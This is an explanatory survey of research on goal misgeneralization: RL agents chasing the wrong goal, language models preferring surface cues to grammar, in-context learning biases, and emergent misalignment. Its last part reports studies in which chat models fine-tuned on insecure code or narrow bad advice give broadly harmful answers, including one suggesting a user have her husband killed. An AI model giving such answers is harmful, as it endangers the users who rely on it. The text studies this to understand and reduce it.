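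Koch and colleagues suggest that agents learn to go to the end of the level because "move right" is a simple rule in terms of actions. They saw the same thing in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway.

In another task, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Here the wrong goal, collecting keys, was a useful step towards the right one, opening chests.

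### Finding the levels that separate two goals

A few levels with the coin elsewhere may not be enough, because an agent that ignores them loses little reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it may stop at this policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

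Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the best achievable reward in a level minus the reward the agent's policy gets. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner has low average regret but high regret in those levels. An automated adversary searches for high-regret levels and presents them more often, until ignoring the cheese substantially lowers the agent's average training reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on the levels it meets later, provided the adversary could have chosen those levels.

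They tested this on three maze tasks, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.001% to 10% of levels. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. They report that 2% had been enough in CoinRun, so the share needed depends on the task. In the task with cheese in the corner, where ordinary training needed about 10%, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The strongest method worked in all three tasks at every nonzero $\alpha$ they tried.

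That method relied on an exact calculation of the best achievable reward, which is rarely available in practice. When the adversary instead estimated this reward from the agent's past scores, training with it did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. High scores were rare in the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the best achievable reward there. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels and that the adversary can find or construct such levels.

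Armstrong and colleagues instead used images from the new levels without any rewards. Their proprietary method explored 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose one, and after further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. Some of the gain over the standard agent may come from practice on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent did not have. But practice alone would not explain why the new agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent ignored.

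### Colour, shape and colour channels

In CoinRun, the agent could learn to seek either a position or an object. Koch and colleagues also built a maze task in which the goal could be either the colour or the shape of a single object. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in the maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent generally went to the gem, so it seemed to rely on colour more than shape.

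Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. This made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time, so in many tests the agent had no real choice. They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and used pure colours. They trained more than 1,000 agents, mostly in groups of 100 that differed only in random seed, and tested them over more than 10 million episodes.

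Most agents trained on the yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of these agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Most of the agents still navigated competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to how the network receives colour. Each image is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green channel. The table shows what is visible in each channel against a black background.

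| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that learned to use only the red channel cannot see the green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel sees both objects equally brightly, and presumably chooses the line because its shape is familiar. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore depend on which channel the agent uses. Both channels work equally well in training, so the channel an agent learns to use can change with the random seed.

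To check this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, though many had no strong preference. The agents' preferences between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$), so channels explain much but not all of the behaviour.

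Another result does not fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which is visible in only one color channel against a black background. They expected these agents to agree when offered a yellow line and a red gem, but about half pursued each. They have no explanation for this.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and looked for unusual behaviour. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Its preference is unlikely to be noise because each comparison used 1,000 levels, although a search through 512 agents will find some oddities by chance. As with the BERT models, researchers who did only a handful of training runs could easily miss such a case.

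### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training predicts these preferences. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, then trained some of them on a second object. They then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agent had never been trained to reach.

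Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the earlier maze result. But the preference depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects of other shapes, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

Their model of this process adds the values of an object's features to get the value of the object. Training on an object raises its features' values until the total reaches a fixed level, and features with greater strength, which the network learns faster, gain more. The fitted strengths are about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. If the values start at zero and small interactions are ignored, a feature's share of the total is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of the object's features. A cross therefore gets $8.9/(8.9+4.5)$,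 or 66%, of the value of a red cross, while a diamond gets $3.5/(3.5+4.5)$, or 44%, of the value of a red diamond. The linear model with inputs $4z$ and $z$ divided its output in the same way, with strengths of 16 and 1.

The model also explains why the order of training can matter. An agent that has trained on a red diamond already values red, so later training on a red cross adds less value. In the experiments, such an agent valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked.

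The model used one set of 57 parameters for all the agents and correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.28%. The full model's accuracy fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not measure the seed's effect.

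### Whether the agents have goals

These tests show which cue guides an agent's choice when two cues conflict. Saying that the agent has the wrong goal is a further claim. To make it, Koch and colleagues define a system as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. Under this definition, a network can have a goal without representing it explicitly.

Koch and colleagues applied the definition to simulated paths through a grid. For each path, they compared its probability under a mixture of goal-seeking policies with its probability under a mixture of "devices", which react in a fixed way to whatever is directly ahead. The probability of coming from a goal-seeker was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 6.7% for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. But they generated these paths with hand-written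 rules, so the test shows that the definition can separate the two kinds of failure but doesn't show that the CoinRun agents have goals. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

Brown and Young's results give some support to the goal interpretation. They gave each object a single score per agent and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, again excluding near-ties. Training did not require the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects to be this consistent.

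On the other reading, the agents have only habits, such as "move right" or "approach whatever is bright in the green channel". Consistent choices do not rule this out, since a network that responds more strongly to some features than to others would also rank objects consistently. The rightward policy used by Armstrong and colleagues does not represent a destination, yet it collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent.

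A further test of the CoinRun agent supports the habit reading. Its network has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and they learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Koch and colleagues then made the wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so if the agent's goal were to be at the wall, it should have stopped there. Instead, it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

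The actor's goal may instead have been to get as far right as possible. This also fits the result, so the experiment rules out one particular goal without settling whether the agent has any. A level where the way right led to a dead end, and the agent had to go left to get round it, could help settle this. An agent with the goal of getting far to the right should turn back, while one with only a habit of moving right should get stuck.

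## Language models choosing between grammar and surface cues

Brown and Young's agents carried preferences from one stage of training into the next, and language models do the same on a much larger scale. Models such as BERT learn to predict words in ordinary text during pretraining, and developers then fine-tune them on labelled examples for a particular task. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the network has already learned some features before it is trained on the labels.

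Suppose a network with random weights is trained to classify sentences by the form of their main verb. It must learn what a main verb is from a few thousand labels, while the word "the" is far easier to detect. Pretraining reduces this difference because grammar helps to predict words. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", for example, the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". A pretrained network may therefore already compute grammatical features, which makes them more available in fine-tuning, but it need not use them.

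### A task that fits two rules

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 fine-tuning tasks to test which features pretrained networks use. Each task pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence is in title case. In the training sentences, both features always agree with the label.

In one task, the grammatical feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the".

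| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training, label 0 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
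| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

Every sentence has an "-ing" verb somewhere, so looking for those letters does not help. In the second sentence, "was destroying" is in a subordinate clause, and the main verb is "hated". A network can follow the grammatical rule only if it can tell the two verbs apart.

In the test sentences, the two features predict opposite labels. A network that learned the grammatical rule outputs 1 for the third sentence and 0 for the fourth, while one that learned to detect "the" outputs the reverse. The test sentences also differ in structure from the training sentences, so a network can't succeed by recognising a pattern from training.

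The score is the correlation between the network's answers and the grammatical labels. It is 1 if the network always follows the grammar, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither. If a network follows the grammar on a share $p$ of each kind of test sentence, its score is $2p - 1$, so a score of 0.10 means it follows the grammar 55% of the time.

A network might also follow the surface feature because it cannot detect the grammatical one. To rule this out, Warstadt and colleagues added a control task for each feature, in which that feature alone determines the label. They left out the results of networks that failed the relevant controls.

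### From representing grammar to preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, three on each of four amounts of text. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. The table summarises 3,471 fine-tuning runs. The last column gives the share of disambiguating examples at which models began to favour grammatical rules over surface rules.

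| Words of pretraining text | Preference with no disambiguating examples | Share needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | more than 1% |
| 10 million | surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 100 million | surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | mixed, often grammar | often none |

Most networks passed the controls easily, even after only a million words of pretraining. But networks needed about 100 million words to reliably detect two of the grammatical features, one of which was whether the sentence contains an adjective. They consistently relied on grammar over surface cues only after somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so they could represent grammatical features long before they relied on them.

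A small share of disambiguating examples made a large difference to networks with more pretraining. In one task, the label matched both whether a sentence was in title case and whether it contained an irregular past-tense verb. RoBERTa-base learned the verb rule when 10 of the 10,000 training sentences contradicted the title-case rule. The networks pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 such sentences to learn it robustly, and those pretrained on 1 million words never did.

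Unlike the other comparisons, the one between 1 billion and 30 billion words changes the kind of text as well as the amount. The smaller networks were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa-base's pretraining text also included news and web pages. Some of the change in preference could come from this difference.

The networks favoured only some of the rules that look simple to a person. They relied on title case much more than on grammar, but they mostly did not use sentence length, even when it predicted every label.

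### Extractability and evidence

A control task tests whether a network can learn a feature from thousands of clear labels, but it doesn't measure how much easier one feature is to learn than another. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured this difference in ease and used it to predict which feature a fine-tuned model would use.

They call a feature extractable if a model can learn to detect it quickly and accurately. They measure this by description length, using the prequential method described earlier, so a feature that a classifier learns quickly needs few bits. The relative extractability of the core feature is

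$$\frac{\text{description length of the shortcut}}{\text{description length of the core feature}},$$

which is above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract. Their measure of evidence is the share of training examples that have the shortcut feature but not the core feature.

They first trained a small recurrent network, without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1, the two description lengths were similar, at about 360 and 290 bits, and the network learned the core feature perfectly even when only 0.1% of the examples distinguished it from the shortcut. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. The description length of this feature was about 398,000 bits,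 almost twice the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels without a model, because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted. The figure is therefore better read as a sign of difficulty than as the true length of the rule.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature is whether the word "ever" appears where English allows it. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The shortcut is to accept any sentence with a negative word, so it accepts both.

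Across the pairs, the more extractable the core feature was, the smaller the share of disambiguating examples a model needed to become almost perfect. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn it without any disambiguating examples.

This helps explain why networks represent grammar before they prefer it. If more pretraining keeps making grammatical features easier to extract, a network will pass the controls early but start to prefer grammatical features only when they are about as easy to extract as the surface feature. However, Lovering and colleagues did not vary the amount of pretraining, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability causes a model's choice. Measuring how fast a model learns each feature separately is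 also close to measuring which feature it prefers, a problem shared by the predictions for coloured digits.

### The BabyLM challenge

The grammar tasks come from a debate about how children learn language. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear fit infinitely many grammars, and that inborn constraints lead children to the right one. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, with limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, which tested 162 submitted models on six of the 20 ambiguous tasks.

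The same design, ELC-BERT, won both tracks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that it scored −0.01 on the ambiguous tasks after pretraining on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million. A score of 0.10 means that the model followed the grammar about 55% of the time. Most other entries followed surface features more often than grammar.

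A score of 0.10 is still better than the clear preference for surface cues that Warstadt and colleagues found with the same amount of text. Repetition may explain some of the improvement, since the 100-million-word version of ELC-BERT was trained on its text more than 450 times. It processed about as many training samples as BERT, from a dataset about 3% as large.

The challenge also tested Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta pretrained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its published average was 0.26, which looks like a preference for grammar. But *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023), the paper that introduced ELC-BERT, explains that this part of the challenge consists of five control tasks and six ambiguous ones. If $c$ is the average control score and $x$ the average preference score, then

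$$\frac{5c + 6x}{11} = 0.26.$$

The preference score $x$ is positive only if $c$ is below 0.57. If Llama 2 scored perfectly on the controls, $x$ would be −0.36. Since models usually do well on the controls, Llama 2 probably preferred surface features on these tasks, even though it had far more pretraining than RoBERTa-base.

RoBERTa-base averaged 0.24 in the same evaluation, so it probably also preferred surface features there, although it often preferred grammar in the original experiment. The challenge used fewer tasks, removed sentences with rare words and had its own fine-tuning settings. A model's preference therefore seems to depend on how it is fine-tuned and tested as well as on its pretraining.

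Later rounds of the challenge dropped these tasks. Bazin and colleagues conclude from this and other grammar tests that current models do not refute Chomsky's argument, because these models still need far more text than children do. They cite evidence that children reach adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

### One strength score per feature

A 2026 project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested many more features on newer models. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on texts in which two features always agreed. In one case, one class was computer code with Spanish wording and the other was English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model classified them by language.

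They ran 1,326 such contests among 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts the average log-odds that the model follows one feature over the other. If the difference is 3, for example, the predicted odds are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. When they left out one pair at a time and calculated the scores from the rest, they correctly predicted the left-out pair's winner in 92.4% of cases.

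The strongest features included language and the use of digits in place of letters, both of which are visible throughout a text. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. In one test, the model classified by emotional tone even when every sentence in a text was false. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore learn tone instead if tone and lying were correlated in its training data.

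Measuring extractability as Lovering and colleagues define it requires training a classifier on each feature. The Redwood project found a measure that takes less computation: how much a feature changes the model's internal activity just before it answers. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the strength scores. The ranking of features was also similar in four other models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92.

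A single score can't account for every result. The model learned mood when one class contained confident, happy texts and the other hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy. When two features had similar strengths, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, and the model learned neither in about 40% of runs. An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and the write-up gives the overall picture about an 80% chance of being correct.

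The researchers also added examples that contradicted the stronger feature, and found that the number of these examples mattered rather than their share of the training data. This roughly agrees with the compression formula, in which the required number of disambiguating examples varies much less than the required share.

Familiar surface cues also affect larger models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tests whether models can judge if one sentence implies another, the task on which identically fine-tuned BERT models differed so much. It finds that large language models perform poorly on examples that combine five cues suggesting the same wrong answer, including shared words and a shorter second sentence.

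### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Users can also give a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and ask it to label a new one. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Many rules usually fit so few examples.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels fit both sentiment and topic. When given positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, both versions mostly labelled them by sentiment. They also tended to use sentiment over cues such as length, punctuation or the presence of a particular word, which are simpler by most definitions.

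On tasks with pairs of sentences, the base version tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while the version OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions relied more on meaning. Instruction training may have caused this difference, but the two versions also had different pretraining data.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less favoured feature. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the instruction-trained version followed each of two such features instead of judging whether one sentence implied the other.

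| Change to the prompt | Government text or fiction | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 39.2 |
| Labels that name the feature | 95.5 | 36.0 |
| An instruction | 70.7 | 35.4 |
| An explanation after each example | 76.4 | 42.3 |
| Half the examples disambiguating | 66.0 | 51.9 |

Naming the feature worked very well for the type of text but not for shared words. Even when eight of the 16 examples showed that the labels followed shared words, the model used that rule only about half the time. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task, which would make an unusual rule hard to convey.

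Models can also prefer rules that are simple in a more formal sense. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences from a simple family of rules and from a complex family that could reproduce any rule in the simple one. When the examples in a prompt came from the simple family, the transformers favoured that family, although both fitted the examples. GPT-4 showed a similar preference when given examples of Boolean functions.

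Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose rules have two yes/no inputs, $a$ and $b$. The simple family contains the four rules that ignore $b$, the complex family contains all 16 rules, and both families are equally likely at first. In three examples, the answer is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when both are 1 or only $a$ is 1. One of the four simple rules ("the answer is $a$") and two of the 16 complex rules fit these examples. The odds are therefore $1/4$ to $2/16$, or 2 to 1, in favour of the simple family. For the remaining case, where only $b$ is 1, the simple rule gives 0, while one of the two complex rules gives 0 and the other gives 1. The probability of 0 is therefore $2/3 + 1/3 \times 1/2 = 5/6$.

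This explains a model's preference between families it has learned to expect. It does not make a rule based on shared words more likely than one based on sentence meaning when training has made meaning the more familiar task.

Larger models still depend on which examples a prompt contains. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters on the same questions, with either ambiguous examples or an equal number of examples that point to a single rule. Accuracy was consistently higher with the unambiguous examples, and the advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

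## Chat models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on medical questions, each paired with a confident but harmful answer. At least two rules fit these examples equally well: give harmful answers only to medical questions, or give harmful answers to every question. The rules produce different answers when a user asks about cooking or a loan. Harmless answers to cooking questions would rule out the second rule, but the training set has none.

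In experiments of this kind, models often become harmful well outside the topic of their training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. One answer suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband have him killed, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* reports.

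Two controls help show what the model learned from the insecure code. A model trained on the same prompts with secure code showed no misalignment. A model trained on the insecure code also showed none when the prompts were changed so that users asked for it for educational purposes. With those prompts, the answers also fit the rule "do what the user asks", which gives no reason to be harmful elsewhere. A model can therefore learn different rules from the same answers, depending on the requests that come before them.

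### A shared line for five models

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far such behaviour spreads. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour with a short description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". Persona generalisation occurs when training on one topic makes the persona appear on others.

The researchers fine-tuned five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters: two from the Qwen family, one each from the Llama and OLMo families, and Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. For the unsafe persona, they trained the models on bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then tested the models on both topics and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, they trained the models on legal or medical questions. Another language model judged each answer, and the rate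 for a topic is the share of answers it judged to show the persona.

The researchers varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$. On the largest model they also varied other settings, such as the number of examples and passes through the data. They compared each model's rate on the training topic, $p_{\text{in}}$, with its rate on another topic, $p_{\text{out}}$, and found that

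$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, which Miller and colleagues used for classification accuracy. It converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so a rise from 84% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84%.

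The two rules from the medical example correspond to two extreme lines. A model that gave bad answers only on its training topic would have $p_{\text{out}}$ near zero however high $p_{\text{in}}$ rose. A model that ignored the topic would have equal rates, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. Sycophancy came close to the second line, while unsafe advice fell between the two, with a slope of about 0.6 to 0.7 from medicine to home repairs.

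Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models for each pair of topics. In all 14 of their main pooled fits, the line explained at least 90% of the variance ($R^2 \ge 0.9$). That is impressive for models with different architectures, although, as with accuracy on the line, a wide spread of models makes a high $R^2$ easier to get. Here the spread was wide because the learning rates produced models ranging from almost unchanged to thoroughly retrained.

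Predicting a new model's behaviour is harder. The researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers, and typical errors were about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, $R^2$ was negative, so the line did worse than always guessing the new model's average rate. One exception was OLMo, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. So models trained on the same data can differ in how far the behaviour spreads.

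### Training only some of the layers

A developer who wants the narrow rule might try regularisation, since limiting the size of the update could limit how far its effects reach. Mukherjee and colleagues tried two common forms on the largest Qwen model. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Low-rank training (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a change to each weight matrix built from a small number of patterns. They varied this number, called the rank, from 1 to 256.

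Neither weight decay nor LoRA rank changed the slope by more than 0.13. These settings mostly moved a model along the line, so a model that gave less unsafe advice on other topics also gave less on its training topic. The weight decay result is not surprising, because one pass through 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes only 128 steps. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and the strongest decay tested, 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, or about 0.13% over the whole run. The LoRA result is better evidence, because a rank of 1 severely restricts how the weights can change.

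Changing which layers could learn had a larger effect. The researchers froze most of the network and trained only three consecutive layers. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when training the first three layers and 0.37 when training the last three.

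The table shows what these two slopes would mean if both lines had the same intercept. The intercept, $\alpha = -0.5$, is invented.

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | Elsewhere, slope 0.63 | Elsewhere, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

A lower slope therefore reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. The measured rates follow this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs that trained the first layers with runs that trained the last layers, matching runs with nearly the same rate of unsafe answers on the training topic. Over all 1,450 comparisons, the median difference on other topics was only about 2 percentage points in favour of the last layers. The median difference was 28 points where both runs gave unsafe answers to at least half the questions on the training topic.

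Weight decay and LoRA still let every layer change. When only the last three layers are trained, the network processes the question almost exactly as before, and only the final steps can learn to respond differently. An activation steering experiment gives little support to the idea that the features behind general harmfulness sit in earlier layers, out of reach of such training. The researchers took the average difference between a model's internal activity on unsafe and safe answers, and added it at one layer of a model that had not been fine-tuned. Adding it in the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The researchers leave the cause of the layer effect open.

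The effect also appeared outside harmful behavior, in a test on ordinary reading comprehension. Training later layers again gave a lower slope between accuracy on the training source and accuracy on other texts and languages. But for sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

The matched runs are direct evidence of underdetermination. They used the same kind of data and produced nearly the same rate of unsafe answers on the training topic, but very different rates on other topics. The choice of trainable layers is therefore part of the inductive bias. However, the models may not fit the training data equally well, since two models can give equally unsafe advice while assigning different probabilities to the exact wording of the training answers.

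### Searching for a narrower solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared runs by their training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that either fell smoothly or repeatedly rose and fell. A temporary rise in the learning rate might move the weights from one solution to another, perhaps a narrower one.

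Some runs had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions than other runs. With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage in alignment score was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more, it shrank to between 1 and 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Runs that fitted the bad advice better generally scored worse on the unrelated questions.

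This was one model trained on one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to the same solution. Other work suggests that narrow solutions exist but are harder to reach. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and has a lower loss. If the broad solution does fit the data better, this is not pure underdetermination, because the data slightly favour that solution.

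Some of the broad harm may also come from fine-tuning itself. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. A model can lose part of its earlier safety training without learning a rule about being harmful.

### Harm that fades with distance

These models' behaviour varies greatly between questions, so "be harmful in general" is a poor description of what they learn. To predict this variation, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in the original model, then used it to fit a linear predictor of the harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the predictor explained between about 20% and 50% of the variance in that score.

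Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a simpler predictor. They averaged the original model's internal activity over all the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt lay from that average. After fine-tuning, answers were more harmful for prompts closer to the training data. The mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because they averaged the scores over groups of prompts and reported the result from the best layer for each model.

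The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks without changing its content, and did the reverse with insecure code. Misalignment on the standard questions fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. A model that had learned only "be harmful" would not be so sensitive to format.

Disambiguating examples also have a limited effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The safe recipes contradict the rule "be harmful in general", and the models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but they gave some when the question involved fish or the sea. The training data were still consistent with the rule "be harmful when the subject is fish", which applies well beyond recipes.

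Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, kept the subject the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's question. They fine-tuned models under 15 system prompts to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, then tested whether the behaviour appeared under the other prompts.

They hypothesize that a model has a default persona, the one it shows without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. The effects of training that changes this persona should spread widely, while the effects of training under a very different persona should stay local. To test this, they measured how much each system prompt changed the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved the model from its default, the more the learned behaviour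 stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

Earlier training could make a behaviour spread further beyond the system prompt it was trained under. A model trained to flatter users under one system prompt did so 20.7 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. When the model had first learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, the gap was 7.4 points. Mentioning goblins is unrelated to flattery, so the earlier training seems to have changed how the model generalises as well as what it does.

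A penalty can also reduce how far a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and penalised any change in its answers under the default prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while those under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Mixing in the original model's own answers to the default prompt worked about as well. Both methods add information about cases where the broad and narrow rules disagree, whereas weight decay and LoRA limit the update without favouring either rule.

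### Disputes over what counts as broad

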